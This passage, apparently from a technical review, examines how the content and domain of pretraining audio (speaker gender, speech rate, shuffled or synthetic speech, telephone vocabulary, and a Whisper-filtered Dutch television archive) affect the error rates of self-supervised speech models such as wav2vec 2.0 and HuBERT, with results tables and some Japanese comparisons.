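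The pretraining domain probably has some effect independent of decoding. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) tested how well spoken words can be told apart using models' internal features, and the models ranked differently on LibriSpeech and Switchboard. AV-HuBERT, which was pretrained on videos of TED talks, did better on Switchboard, while most models pretrained on read speech did better on LibriSpeech. The pretraining domain is one possible explanation, though AV-HuBERT's training also used the video.

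When the available text does not match the test speech, a language model may not help. Riviere, Copet and Synnaeve (2021), in *ASR4REAL*, tested a large wav2vec 2.0 model, pretrained and fine-tuned on audiobooks, on conversations from the Buckeye corpus. Its median WER across speakers was 32.6% without a language model and 34.6% with one built from audiobook text and used at its recommended settings. Choosing the best settings on the test data itself lowered the median only to 31.0%. A developer who has plenty of untranscribed conversation but no conversational text should therefore expect more errors than Hsu and colleagues' telephone results suggest.

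## Changing one property of the pretraining speech at a time

The telephone calls and audiobooks that Hsu and colleagues used differed in speaking style, recording quality and vocabulary all at once. Two later studies changed one property of the pretraining speech at a time and kept the fine-tuning and test data the same. In *Don't Speak Too Fast*, Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) selected recordings by the speaker's gender, the difficulty of the sentences or the speed of the speech. Sanabria and colleagues altered the audio itself, for example by shuffling the words.

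### Gender, sentence difficulty and speech rate

Meng and colleagues used two small models, APC and TERA, with three layers each, compared with twelve Transformer layers in the base version of wav2vec 2.0. APC learns to predict later frames of sound from earlier ones. TERA learns to reconstruct a recording from a copy in which some stretches of time and some frequencies are altered.

Each pretraining set contained 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's last layer for five tasks: recognising speech sounds, spotting keywords, identifying speakers, classifying intent, and classifying emotion. They did not test whole-sentence recognition. The closest task is recognising speech sounds, scored by phone error rate, which works like WER but counts sounds instead of words.

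Models pretrained on only men or only women usually did worst. Adding 10% to 20% of speech from the other gender brought them close to models pretrained on balanced data. However, tests on frozen models, such as Meng and colleagues', may miss harm that appears after fine-tuning. *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems* (2022) repeated the comparison in French with large wav2vec 2.0 models and about 1,000 hours of audio. When the pretrained models stayed frozen, the WER was between 24.3% and 24.8% whatever the gender mix. Fine-tuning the whole model gave a WER of 14.3% with balanced pretraining and 19.5% or 19.9% with a single gender. The single-gender models had also received fewer training updates, which could explain some of the difference.

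Meng and colleagues varied sentence difficulty using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They compared the 100 hours with the highest perplexity, which contained more rare words and names, with the 100 hours with the lowest, which contained mostly common words. The choice made little difference, with phone error rates differing by less than one percentage point and no other score by more than two. But both sets came from audiobooks, so their language differed much less than the language of books and conversation does.

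For speech rate, they picked the 100 hours with the most words per minute and the 100 hours with the fewest. They also doubled and halved the speed of a standard 100-hour set without changing the pitch.

| Task | Model | Ordinary set | Doubled speed | Halved speed | Fastest speech | Slowest speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds (error rate, lower is better) | TERA | 49.64% | 65.40% | 56.86% | 51.60% | 52.38% |
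| | APC | 50.45% | 65.47% | 54.47% | 51.97% | 51.10% |
| Keywords (accuracy) | TERA | 85.23% | 81.73% | 84.10% | 81.37% | 86.37% |
| | APC | 88.90% | 83.74% | 88.74% | 87.60% | 89.13% |
| Speaker (accuracy) | TERA | 46.20% | 32.35% | 43.16% | 44.30% | 43.50% |
| | APC | 56.94% | 47.55% | 51.92% | 54.63% | 53.36% |
| Intent (accuracy) | TERA | 47.14% | 35.67% | 46.56% | 44.92% | 49.93% |
| | APC | 64.88% | 49.59% | 65.15% | 62.91% | 65.12% |
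| Emotion (accuracy) | TERA | 54.01% | 51.89% | 54.43% | 53.73% | 54.36% |
| | APC | 56.90% | 54.43% | 57.39% | 57.62% | 58.21% |

Pretraining on speech at ordinary speed usually gave the best results, and slowing it down did less harm than speeding it up. In the table, doubling the speed made all ten results worse, while halving it made seven worse and improved the other three by less than half a point. This supports a weaker claim than the abstract's conclusion that the models show "a preference toward a slower speech rate".

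Naturally slow speech did better, beating the ordinary set on keywords, intent and emotion, but it was worse for speech sounds and speakers. The results on speech sounds matter most for speech recognition, and the ordinary set had the best of them. The gaps between the fastest and slowest natural speech were mostly small, and each speed was represented by only one pretraining set.

The artificial speeds may also have changed the amount of audio, since 100 hours of recordings become 50 at double speed and 200 at half speed. Meng and colleagues do not mention correcting for this. Another possible cause is that each sound takes up fewer frames in fast speech, which gives the model less to learn from. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) offers a similar explanation for a different experiment, in which fast speech in the prompt's examples lowered a model's performance and slow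 speech did not.

None of this shows how conversational speech affects pretraining. Doubling the playback speed shortens every sound equally and removes none, whereas people who talk casually vary their speed and drop sounds.

### Synthesising and cutting up the audio

Sanabria and colleagues tested wav2vec 2.0 as a full recogniser. They usually pretrained it on 960 hours of altered or synthetic speech, then fine-tuned it on ten hours of ordinary audiobooks. All WERs below are for LibriSpeech's harder validation set.

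They altered the speech in two ways. One was to change the sequence of words or sounds in a transcript and have a speech synthesiser read the result. One synthesiser, trained on a single reader (the LJSpeech collection), could produce whole sentences. The other, trained on 109 speakers (VCTK), sounded worse, especially in long sentences, so they generated six words at a time and joined the pieces.

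Synthesis allows close control over content but loses much of the variety of human speech. Pretraining on LibriSpeech's text in the single reader's synthetic voice gave a WER of 47.1%, compared with 19.3% for the real recordings.

The other method was to cut up real recordings and shuffle the pieces. Software matched each recording to its transcript to find where every word and speech sound began and ended. The researchers then cut the audio at those points and joined the pieces in a shuffled order. This kept the human voices but created abrupt jumps at the joins. As a control, they shuffled the same number of pieces of the same lengths, but started the cuts at random points.

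Most of these experiments pretrained only the Transformer. The convolutional layers beneath it, called the feature extractor, came from a model already pretrained on the real LibriSpeech recordings and stayed frozen. This was meant to separate the effects of word and sound order from the learning of basic acoustic features. It also limits how much altered audio can worsen the model. With the ready-made extractor, the WER for the single synthetic voice fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. Without any pretraining of the Transformer, the WER was 68.8%.

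### Word order matters less than the order of sounds

Shuffling the words of each utterance removes its grammar. Shuffling the speech sounds also breaks the phonotactics, a language's rules for which sounds can follow which. For example, English words can begin with "tr" but not with "tl".

| Pretraining audio | WER, synthetic speech | WER, real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 35.5% | 19.8% |
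| Words shuffled | 36.5% | 23.9% |
| Random cuts of word length, shuffled | – | 30.5% |
| Speech sounds shuffled | 46.6% | 40.6% |
| Random cuts of sound length, shuffled | – | 39.5% |

In synthetic speech, shuffling the words raised the WER by only 1 point, while shuffling the sounds raised it by 11.1. Shuffling the words raised it more in real recordings, by 4.1 points, probably because of the joins between the shuffled words. Random cuts of the same length produced just as many joins but a much higher WER of 30.5%. Those cuts often fall in the middle of a word, so Sanabria and colleagues conclude that keeping words intact matters in pretraining.

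In the second control, cutting recordings at random points into sound-length pieces gave a WER of 39.5%, slightly better than the 40.6% for cuts between sounds. Much of the harm from shuffling sounds in real recordings could therefore come from having so many joins. The synthetic result is better evidence for an effect of phonotactics because it involves no cutting, although a synthesiser trained on English may pronounce impossible sequences badly.

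The pretraining task offers a plausible explanation. During pretraining, wav2vec 2.0 hides stretches of speech about as long as an average word in LibriSpeech, or three average speech sounds. If words are intact, the visible part of a word helps to identify the hidden part, whatever the order of the words, but neighbouring sounds in random order give little information about the missing ones.

de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, found direct evidence that wav2vec 2.0 learns phonotactics in pretraining. They synthesised a series of sounds ranging from "l" to "r" and placed them where English allows only one of the two, or neither. For ambiguous sounds, the model's internal features leaned towards the permitted one. This bias appeared in the early Transformer layers, even in models without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for speech recognition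 made it stronger.

Some of the benefit of pretraining does not require speech. Sanabria and colleagues invented a language of 44 tones and noises, each about as long as a speech sound, and combined them into made-up words and sentences. Pretraining the Transformer on this language gave a WER of 59.4%, better than the 68.8% without pretraining. Longer tones and noises with no such structure gave 71.2%. All these models used the feature extractor trained on LibriSpeech, and training on the invented language failed without it.

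### The number of voices and the length of phrases

The VCTK synthesiser let Sanabria and colleagues change the number of voices while keeping the text the same.

| Synthetic voices | WER, all layers pretrained on synthetic speech | WER, ready-made feature extractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 37.1% |
| 5 | 48.3% | 37.0% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 37.0% |
| 50 | 40.9% | 33.4% |
| 100 | 39.3% | 32.0% |

Pretraining on more voices lowered the WER, with most of the improvement coming by 50 voices. Going from one voice to 100 lowered it by 14.8 points when all layers learned from synthetic speech, but by only 5.1 points with a frozen, ready-made feature extractor. The frozen extractor therefore reduced the measured effect by almost two-thirds, and it may have reduced the measured effects of other changes too.

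Experiments on real recordings suggest that adding speakers helps less once there are a few hundred. In *More Speaking or More Speakers?*, Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022) pretrained wav2vec 2.0 on subsets of LibriSpeech with different numbers of hours and readers. They fine-tuned each model on ten hours of speech from 251 other readers and tested it on the same harder validation set.

| Pretraining audio | Readers | WER, base model | WER, large model |
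|---|---|---|---|
| About 108 hours | 260 | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| About 108 hours | 2,087 | 39.5% | 46.5% |
| About 430 hours | 2,087 | 21.4% | 21.9% |

Eight times as many readers lowered the base model's WER by 4.4 points, and four times as much audio lowered it by another 18.1. The smaller effect is uncertain because each setting had only one run. With 1,040 readers and about 108 hours, the base model's WER was 47.2%, worse than with 260 readers. These results do not contradict those for synthetic voices, where most of the benefit had appeared by 50 voices, because Berrebbi and colleagues started with many more than that. All their readers were reading audiobooks, so the experiment does not test a wider range of speaking styles.

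Sanabria and colleagues tested prosody with the single-reader synthesiser, which can give a whole sentence natural rhythm and intonation. They made it produce only a few words at a time and joined the results.

| Words synthesised together | WER, all layers pretrained on synthetic speech | WER, ready-made feature extractor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.8% | 42.2% |
| 3 | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 36.4% |
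| Whole sentence | 47.1% | 35.5% |

They conclude that longer spans of prosody are better, but with the ready-made extractor, nearly all the gain came from going from two words to three, and five words were no better than three. Shorter groups also mean more joins, which did damage in the cutting experiments. The models may not need long training to pick up basic prosody. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) tracked the base versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 through pretraining. Simple classifiers could detect pitch and word stress in the models' features at the earliest saved checkpoints, whereas speech sounds became identifiable as pretraining went on.

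### Telephone vocabulary in a synthetic voice

In the most informative experiment for conversational speech, Sanabria and colleagues kept the voice the same and changed the words. They used one VCTK voice to read out both LibriSpeech's text and the transcripts of Switchboard's telephone conversations, then pretrained a separate model on each and fine-tuned both models on audiobooks.

| Text read by the synthetic voice | WER on audiobooks |
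|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 37.1% |
| Switchboard | 39.7% |
| Switchboard and Fisher | 39.7% |

The telephone text raised the WER by 7% in relative terms, whereas they calculate that real telephone recordings raised it by 96.2% in Hsu and colleagues' experiment. If unfamiliar words and sentences had caused most of that rise, the same words in a synthetic voice should also have caused a large one. The small effect suggests that pretraining depends mainly on how speech sounds. Adding the Fisher transcripts greatly increased the amount of audio and the number of different words but made no difference.

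The synthetic telephone text added 2.6 points to a WER of 37.1%. In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, real telephone calls added about ten points to the 10.5% WER with audiobooks. The increase from real calls was therefore about four times as large in percentage points and about fourteen times as large in relative terms. Hsu and colleagues' starting WER was much lower partly because they pretrained on real speech and decoded with a language model.

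A model pretrained on one synthetic voice is also weak to begin with, so it may not learn enough about words for their choice to matter. In addition, the feature extractor was trained on real audiobooks and then frozen, while Hsu and colleagues pretrained every layer on telephone calls. Some of the harm from real calls may therefore have come from the feature extractor.

The experiment used only read speech for fine-tuning and testing. It therefore shows that conversational words in pretraining do little harm to audiobook recognition, but not whether they would help a recogniser transcribe conversation. It also did not test the effect of the vocabulary in the fine-tuning transcripts, from which a recogniser learns to spell.

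The synthetic voice removed the narrow frequency range, the hundreds of speakers and the casual pronunciation of real telephone calls all at once. A synthesiser trained on people reading aloud will tend to pronounce "going to" in full, even where the caller said something closer to "gonna". So the experiment separates vocabulary from everything else, but it does not show how much of the remaining harm comes from speaking style.

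Other evidence supports the view that vocabulary plays a limited role. Meng and colleagues found little difference between pretraining on hard and easy sentences, though their models were small. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal features of six models for pairs of spoken words. In every layer of every model, words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", had more similar features than words with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "puppy". Words with similar meanings were still closer than random pairs, so the models capture something about meaning or use.

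### Telling words apart in audiobooks and conversation

Researchers can also look for domain effects by testing pretrained models without fine-tuning them. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (Pasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023) used a word-discrimination test on LibriSpeech and Switchboard. The test averages a model's features over each of two single-word recordings and uses the distance between the averages to decide whether the words are the same.

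The models ranked differently depending on the test speech, and AV-HuBERT beat all the other base models on Switchboard. WavLM, a relative of HuBERT trained with added noise and overlapping speech, gives a closer comparison because it comes in two sizes. The base model was trained on LibriSpeech alone, while the large one was trained on 94,000 hours of audio that included parliament speeches and spontaneous speech. The large model did better than the base model on Switchboard but worse on LibriSpeech.

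Pasad and colleagues suggest the pretraining domain as an explanation. Size alone would not explain why the larger model did worse on audiobooks. But the two models differ in size as well as in the amount and style of their pretraining audio, so the comparison is much less controlled than Sanabria and colleagues' experiments. *BabAR* (2026) raises the same problem about its comparison of six released models after fine-tuning on children's speech.

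HuBERT and WavLM beat wav2vec 2.0 in both domains, which suggests that the pretraining task also matters. Each model's best-performing layers were similar across the two domains.

In a second test, Pasad and colleagues looked for word boundaries by finding points where a model's features changed sharply. They ran the test on LibriSpeech and on Buckeye, the collection of conversations that Riviere and colleagues had used. Models pretrained only on LibriSpeech lost much more accuracy on Buckeye than the other models did.

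The mismatch may leave information about words in the features but make it harder to use. When Pasad and colleagues trained a small network on labelled words from Switchboard, using features from models pretrained only on LibriSpeech, the differences between models nearly disappeared. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score was 0.93 with features from the base wav2vec 2.0, 0.94 with HuBERT and 0.95 with WavLM. An earlier network that used ordinary spectral features scored 0.84. Telling single words apart is much easier than transcribing a conversation, however, because the test supplies each word's start and end.

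De Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) found similar domain effects for Dutch. In *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, they compared base wav2vec 2.0 models with the same architecture but different pretraining audio, after fine-tuning each on 78 hours of Dutch read aloud.

| Pretraining audio | WER, Dutch audiobooks | WER, Dutch face-to-face conversation |
|---|---|---|
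| Dutch, read and conversational (831 hours) | 15.4% | 65.6% |
| European Parliament, 23 languages (100,000 hours) | 23.1% | 78.8% |
| English audiobooks (960 hours) | 32.3% | 84.4% |
| Sounds other than speech (600 hours) | 58.6% | 94.9% |

In tests of the models' internal features, the Dutch model's advantage was generally larger on conversation than on audiobooks, which de Heer Kloots and colleagues attribute to the conversations in its pretraining audio. The WERs support this less clearly. The Dutch model's WER was lower than the parliament model's by 13.2 points on conversation and 7.7 on audiobooks, but the relative reductions were 17% and 33%, respectively. Language and speaking style also changed together, so a fairer test would compare the Dutch model with one pretrained only on Dutch read aloud.

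Even the Dutch model got almost two-thirds of the words wrong in conversational speech. Its pretraining audio included spontaneous conversations and interviews, but it was fine-tuned only on transcribed read speech.

### Larger collections and larger models

Recent larger studies have mostly varied which recordings to include and have not altered the audio, so the evidence on shuffling still comes from Sanabria and colleagues' experiments with wav2vec 2.0. Among these recent studies, the one by Whetten and colleagues is the closest to a controlled comparison. They used a model with about 100 million parameters and ran the experiment on 25,000 hours of speech, then again on 2,500 hours. With the 2,500 hours, pretraining on a half selected for varied content gave a WER of 20.39%, slightly worse than the 19.82% from a random half. This fits the earlier findings that the content of pretraining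 speech matters little.

Pretraining on only the longest utterances again gave a lower WER than using the full collection, 19.02% against 19.39%. Combining long utterances with varied speakers lowered it slightly further, to 18.97%. In the larger collection, this combination reached 17.42%, the best result of all. These sets differed most in length from the fine-tuning data, which was mostly short utterances, so a closer match does not always help. Whetten and colleagues suggest that long utterances give the model richer context or a harder task. Selecting by length may also have changed the mix of speaking styles, because their collection combines several sources that probably differ in typical utterance length.

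In *Pantagruel*, Le, Pelloin and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger addition on a French model with 313 million parameters, adding 100,000 hours from the French radio and television archive to 14,000 hours of mixed speech. The WER on Common Voice's read sentences rose slightly, and they suspect that the difference between broadcasts and read sentences caused this. The archive also contains music, films and other material, and they estimate that only about 75% of its audio is speech.

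## Dutch television: pretraining on a broadcast archive

Le and colleagues added their broadcast archive to a large collection of other speech. Vaessen, Ordelman and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Self-supervised learning of speech representations with Dutch archival data*, tried to pretrain wav2vec 2.0 on television alone. Their recordings came from the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision and date from 1972 to 2022. Television has a wider range of speaking styles than audiobooks, but it also contains theme tunes, applause and people talking over one another. Researchers have also pretrained models on Finnish archive recordings and on Sámi radio.

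### Why pretraining on the raw archive failed

Vaessen and colleagues filtered 182,000 hours of audio down to 81,000. They used the archive's catalogue data to drop genres they thought unlikely to contain a good variety of speech, such as nightly news and sports, and kept others such as news analysis, quizzes and documentaries. They also removed programmes longer than three hours and probable duplicates, meaning consecutive broadcasts with the same title, summary and publication date.

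Because wav2vec 2.0 trains on short pieces of audio, they cut up the programmes with Pyannote, a toolkit that detects speech. Many of the pieces still contained music, noise or overlapping speakers, and pretraining failed. To find out which of these was to blame, they added each one to clean audiobooks. They pretrained base models on altered versions of LibriSpeech's 960 hours, fine-tuned them on 100 hours of unaltered audiobooks and decoded greedily. These are the WERs on the harder test set when they altered 10% or 33% of the utterances:

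| Change to the pretraining audio | 10% altered | 33% altered |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader mixed in | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| Noise mixed in | 32.3% | 33.2% |
| Instrumental music mixed in | 31.8% | 35.6% |
| Vocals mixed in | diverged | diverged |
| Complete songs mixed in | diverged | diverged |
| Utterances replaced with noise | 33.9% | 42.0% |
| Utterances replaced with music | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Without any alteration, the WER was 31.5%. That is high for audiobooks, probably because the model was trained for only 50,000 steps, with five minutes of audio per step.

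Mixing in vocals did the most damage. Training diverged at every learning rate tried and produced no usable model. It's unclear why. Mixing in a second person reading aloud or a small amount of instrumental music did little harm. Replacing whole utterances with tracks from the same music collection raised the WER but did not make training diverge, so the problem seems to arise when someone sings over speech.

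A change of speaker within an utterance also raised the WER. When Vaessen and colleagues joined pairs of utterances by the same reader, the WER rose only to 32.9%, but it rose to 39.2% when they joined utterances by different readers. The pretraining task may explain this, because the model can rule out many distractors by voice alone when a recording has two speakers.

### Segmenting the archive with Whisper

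Vaessen and colleagues then used Whisper, a supervised speech recogniser, to choose the audio. They reasoned that a passage Whisper could transcribe probably contained speech clear enough for pretraining. They used the transcripts only to select and cut the audio, so the pretraining remained self-supervised.

They compared several ways of doing this on 4,000 randomly chosen broadcasts, about 2,500 hours in total. Some used Whisper alone and others used WhisperX, which also aligns the words with the audio and labels the speakers. The table shows results for base models fine-tuned and tested on the same source, either Dutch audiobooks or Dutch sentences from Common Voice.

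| Segmentation | Average length | WER, audiobooks | WER, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive 30-second pieces | 30 s | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| Whisper, merged into sentences, at least 3 s | 4.3 s | 16.5% | 12.8% |
| WhisperX, split by speaker | 3.8 s | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| WhisperX, merged by speaker, at least 3 s | 13 s | 17.1% | 14.0% |

Pretraining diverged on two other versions of the data. One used Whisper's segments as they were, and the other merged them into sentences but dropped only those shorter than one second. Raising that minimum to three seconds prevented the divergence and produced the best run. Short segments are not a problem in themselves, since pretraining did not diverge on the WhisperX segments, which averaged 3.8 seconds. Some of Whisper's shortest segments may have contained no speech.

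The 30-second pieces complicate the explanation based on music. They were a naive baseline, so they presumably included whatever music was in the programmes, but the model still trained. This suggests that pretraining on uncleaned television can work under some conditions. Cleaning the audio with WhisperX did help, lowering the WER by a relative 13% on audiobooks and 21% on Common Voice.

For the full archive, Vaessen and colleagues chose WhisperX, the last method in the table. They expected Whisper alone to do slightly better, but it had taken 50 hours to process the sample, compared with 40 for WhisperX. The software removed segments labelled as music, joined neighbouring segments by the same speaker and dropped anything shorter than three seconds. This discarded 31% of the 81,000 hours and left 55,700 hours, in 16.9 million segments averaging 11.9 seconds.

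### Methods designed around audiobooks

Vaessen and colleagues argue that self-supervised methods are "overfit on a meta level". Researchers develop most of these methods on LibriSpeech or similar recordings because read speech is easy to obtain. They keep the designs and settings that work there, so the methods come to depend on the properties of audiobooks. These properties, which television audio lacks until it is cleaned, include utterances of up to about 30 seconds, speech throughout, a single speaker, little noise and no music.

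The simulations only partly support this argument. Vaessen and colleagues fine-tuned and tested every simulated model on clean audiobooks, so each change also made the pretraining audio less like the test speech. Some of the harm could therefore come from domain mismatch. The divergence with vocals is stronger evidence, because mismatch alone would not normally stop a model from training. But Vaessen and colleagues tested only wav2vec 2.0, and music might affect HuBERT less because its training task is different.

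Two of the self-supervised models in *BabAR* were trained on much messier audio, day-long recordings from family homes. One is a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 4,300 hours of American English, and the other is BabyHuBERT, trained on 13,000 hours in several languages. These recordings contain children, overlapping speech and background noise. So pretraining does not strictly require audio like LibriSpeech's, although home recordings may contain less singing over speech than television does.

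The cleaning method may have the same bias. Vaessen and colleagues compared their segmentations only on audiobooks and Common Voice, which are both read speech. If one version had kept more conversation and therefore worked better on conversational speech, these tests would not have shown it.

### Results on broadcast news

Vaessen and colleagues pretrained a wav2vec 2.0 model on the cleaned archive alone. They also continued pretraining XLS-R, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model, on the same 55,700 hours. They tested the models on Dutch broadcast news from N-Best, a 2008 evaluation of speech recognisers. The last column below gives results after fine-tuning on the parts of the Spoken Dutch Corpus that N-Best had set as training material, except Southern Dutch telephone conversations. All models are large, and all decoding was greedy.

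| Pretraining audio | WER on audiobooks, fine-tuned on audiobooks | WER on news, fine-tuned on audiobooks | WER on news, fine-tuned on Common Voice | WER on news, fine-tuned on Spoken Dutch Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks, 1,000 h | 15.9% | 45.0% | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Dutch, older model, 20,000 h | 16.1% | 32.8% | 25.6% | 14.7% |
| 53 languages (XLSR-53), 56,000 h | 13.0% | 38.1% | 28.1% | 14.3% |
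| 128 languages (XLS-R), 436,000 h | 13.4% | 33.6% | 25.9% | 13.2% |
| Dutch television, 55,700 h | 13.3% | 28.5% | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| XLS-R, then Dutch television | 11.3% | 24.1% | 18.1% | 9.5% |

When XLS-R was fine-tuned on transcribed audiobooks, continued pretraining on the archive lowered its WER on news from 33.6% to 24.1%. Better-matched transcripts had a larger effect: fine-tuning the original XLS-R on the Spoken Dutch Corpus lowered its WER to 13.2%. Continued pretraining on the archive followed by fine-tuning on the Spoken Dutch Corpus brought it to 9.5%, slightly better than the 10% that an earlier benchmark had reported for Whisper large-v2.

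Pretraining on the archive closed 39% of the gap between having only audiobook transcripts and having matching ones, by the measure Hsu and colleagues used for telephone calls: (33.6 − 24.1) / (33.6 − 9.5). With Common Voice transcripts in place of audiobook ones, it closed 48%. Both shares are below the roughly 65% that Hsu and colleagues' base models gave for telephone calls, perhaps because XLS-R had already learned from very varied audio. The archive also matched its test data less closely than the telephone calls matched theirs, because Vaessen and colleagues had removed the nightly news.

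Combining all the transcripts did not give the best result on every test set. Fine-tuning the last model in the table on audiobooks, Common Voice and the Spoken Dutch Corpus together raised its WER from 9.5% to 10.6% on news and from 11.3% to 12.7% on audiobooks, but lowered it from 7.1% to 6.2% on Common Voice.

The archive was also of little use without enough training. A base model pretrained on five minutes of television per step had a WER of 30.9% on Dutch audiobooks, compared with 25.8% for a base model pretrained with the same settings on only 960 hours of English audiobooks. Raising the batch to 40 minutes lowered the television model's WER to 16.7%. With five-minute batches, the model processed about 33,000 hours of audio in 400,000 steps, so it could have covered at most 60% of the archive.

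### Dutch-only and multilingual pretraining

In their abstract, Vaessen and colleagues conclude that monolingual pretraining is more robust to out-of-domain data. Their best evidence is the comparison with XLSR-53. That model and the Dutch television model were pretrained on about the same number of hours of audio and processed the same total amount, counting repetitions. After fine-tuning on audiobooks, the two performed almost equally on audiobooks, but the Dutch model's WER on news was 9.6 points lower.

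The news test was clearly out-of-domain for fine-tuning on audiobooks, but the paper's description of it as out-of-domain for all the pretraining data is only partly right. The archive consists of television, including news analysis, and its presenters, studios and topics probably resemble those of broadcast news. The Dutch model may have done well because its pretraining data matched the test in genre as well as language.

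The older Dutch model helps separate the two, because its 20,000 hours did not come from this archive. After fine-tuning on audiobook transcripts, it had a WER of 32.8% on news, against 38.1% for XLSR-53, so more than half of the 9.6-point advantage appeared without the archive. But it was only 0.8 points better than XLS-R, which had processed about 13 times as much audio in training, and it was 1.5 points worse after fine-tuning on the Spoken Dutch Corpus. Pretraining on a smaller Dutch collection therefore seems to beat multilingual pretraining with a similar training budget, but not necessarily with a far larger one.

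Continued pretraining on the archive also helped with speech that wasn't from broadcasts. It lowered XLS-R's WER on Common Voice's read sentences from 12.2% to 7.1% (a 42% reduction), while its WER on news fell by 28% to 30%, depending on the transcripts. Learning more Dutch explains the gain on read sentences better than familiarity with broadcasting does, since that familiarity would be expected to help more with news.

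Research on Japanese also suggests that the pretraining language matters. Ashihara, Moriya and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of Language Dependency for Japanese Self-Supervised Speech Representation Models*, pretrained a base-size wav2vec 2.0 model on 516 hours of academic presentations and simulated public speeches from the Corpus of Spontaneous Japanese, then fine-tuned it on 48 hours of newspaper articles read aloud. Its character error rate on read newspaper speech was 6.5%, compared with 7.1% for XLSR-53 and 6.9% for XLS-R. A large model pretrained on English audiobooks, which matched the test speech in style but not in language, had an error rate of 8.1%.

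They also varied the amount of Japanese audio. About 200 hours were enough to match the multilingual models, and it made little difference whether the audio came from the talks or television. This is better evidence than the Dutch news test in one respect, because neither source closely resembles newspaper reading. ABCI's *少量データで性能を発揮するAI開発のための音声音響基盤モデルの構築と利活用*, a report on a project that ran until March 2026, gives a similar result for a variant of HuBERT that learns from compressed audio, which performed best when the pretraining audio was in the same language as the task.

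But pretraining in the target language does not guarantee a better model. Vaessen and colleagues also pretrained a base model on 1,550 hours of Dutch audiobooks, using the small batch. Its WER on Dutch audiobooks was 31.2%, again worse than the 25.8% of the model pretrained on English audiobooks. They attribute this to the small number of readers in the Dutch recordings. Their best system was multilingual, since it started from XLS-R and so combined 128 languages with the Dutch archive.

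### Speech that the Whisper filter may remove

Vaessen and colleagues did not report what kinds of speech the cleaning discarded, so readers can only infer whether it removed much spontaneous or overlapping speech.

Whisper has trouble with such speech. In *日本語方言の音声認識における学習データの規模と特性*, Matsuzaki, Taniguchi and Sakaguchi (松﨑, 谷口 and 坂口, 2026) tested its large version on COJADS, a corpus of natural conversations in Japanese dialects that includes background noise and overlapping speech. The median CER was 57.8%, compared with about 4% on read Japanese from Common Voice. Dialect must account for part of this difference, so the difference overstates the difficulty of spontaneous speech alone.

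But the Dutch filter removed only passages for which Whisper wrote nothing, so it could keep badly transcribed conversation. Matsuzaki and colleagues found that when the input is short or silent, Whisper sometimes writes stock phrases unrelated to the recording, such as a sentence thanking the audience, so the filter could even keep some audio without speech.

The three-second minimum is a more likely cause of bias. Conversation is full of short replies, and utterances in COJADS average 1.8 seconds. WhisperX's speaker labels would separate a quick "yes" from the sentence it interrupts, and the minimum would then remove the "yes". Joining neighbouring segments by the same speaker keeps some short remarks, but not a one-word answer between two of another speaker's questions. The remaining data probably has a higher proportion of long turns and fewer exchanges than the original programmes.

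The total amount of speech lost may still be modest. If the Dutch programmes contain as much non-speech as Le and colleagues estimated for the French archive, non-speech could account for most of the 31% that Vaessen and colleagues discarded. The earlier selection by genre could also have shifted the mix of styles both towards and away from scripted speech, because nightly news is largely scripted and sports commentary is mostly improvised.

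Subtitles offer another way to clean television recordings. In *Construction of a Large-scale Japanese ASR Corpus on TV Recordings*, Ando and Fujihara (2021) kept the segments in which the audio and subtitles matched, which gave them over 2,000 hours of transcribed speech. A supervised recogniser trained on these segments did better on Japanese TEDx talks than one trained on the Corpus of Spontaneous Japanese. But subtitles often tidy up casual speech, so keeping only matching segments probably also favours people who speak in full sentences.

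A test on conversation would show whether any of this matters in practice. De Heer Kloots and colleagues' test on face-to-face Dutch conversation would be more suitable for this than N-Best's broadcast news.

### Izanami and Kushinada

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) released two families of models pretrained on television in March 2025. Izanami uses wav2vec 2.0 and Kushinada uses HuBERT. Imprt's *SSL model*, AIST's collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a base and a large version of each. According to imprt's model cards, the base version of Kushinada was pretrained on 62,215 hours and the base version of Izanami on 5,313 hours.

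AIST extracted the audio for both with voice activity detection, the kind of method that had failed for Vaessen and colleagues. Izanami is the closer comparison because it uses the same pretraining method as the Dutch models. It suggests that television audio does not always need a filter like Whisper, although the Japanese programmes may have contained less music or AIST's detector may have removed more of it.

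*The Release of Japanese Speech Foundation Models "Izanami" and "Kushinada"* (AIST, 2025) presents the models as an answer to the shortage of conversational data. It describes the training audio as rich in emotional expression and says developers can use the models to build accurate systems from small amounts of labelled speech, including emotional conversations and older people's speech. It leaves better recognition of dialects to future work.

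The published result on emotion is strong but comes from acted speech. In his slides *日本語音声基盤モデルの構築と利活用*, Fukayama (深山), the leader of the AIST team, reports that a classifier using Kushinada's features identified which of four emotions an actor was expressing in 84.67% of cases, compared with 70.10% to 72.90% for English or multilingual models. The classifier had only about 11 hours of training data. This test may suit Kushinada particularly well because television drama contains a lot of acted emotion. People express emotion less clearly in ordinary conversation.

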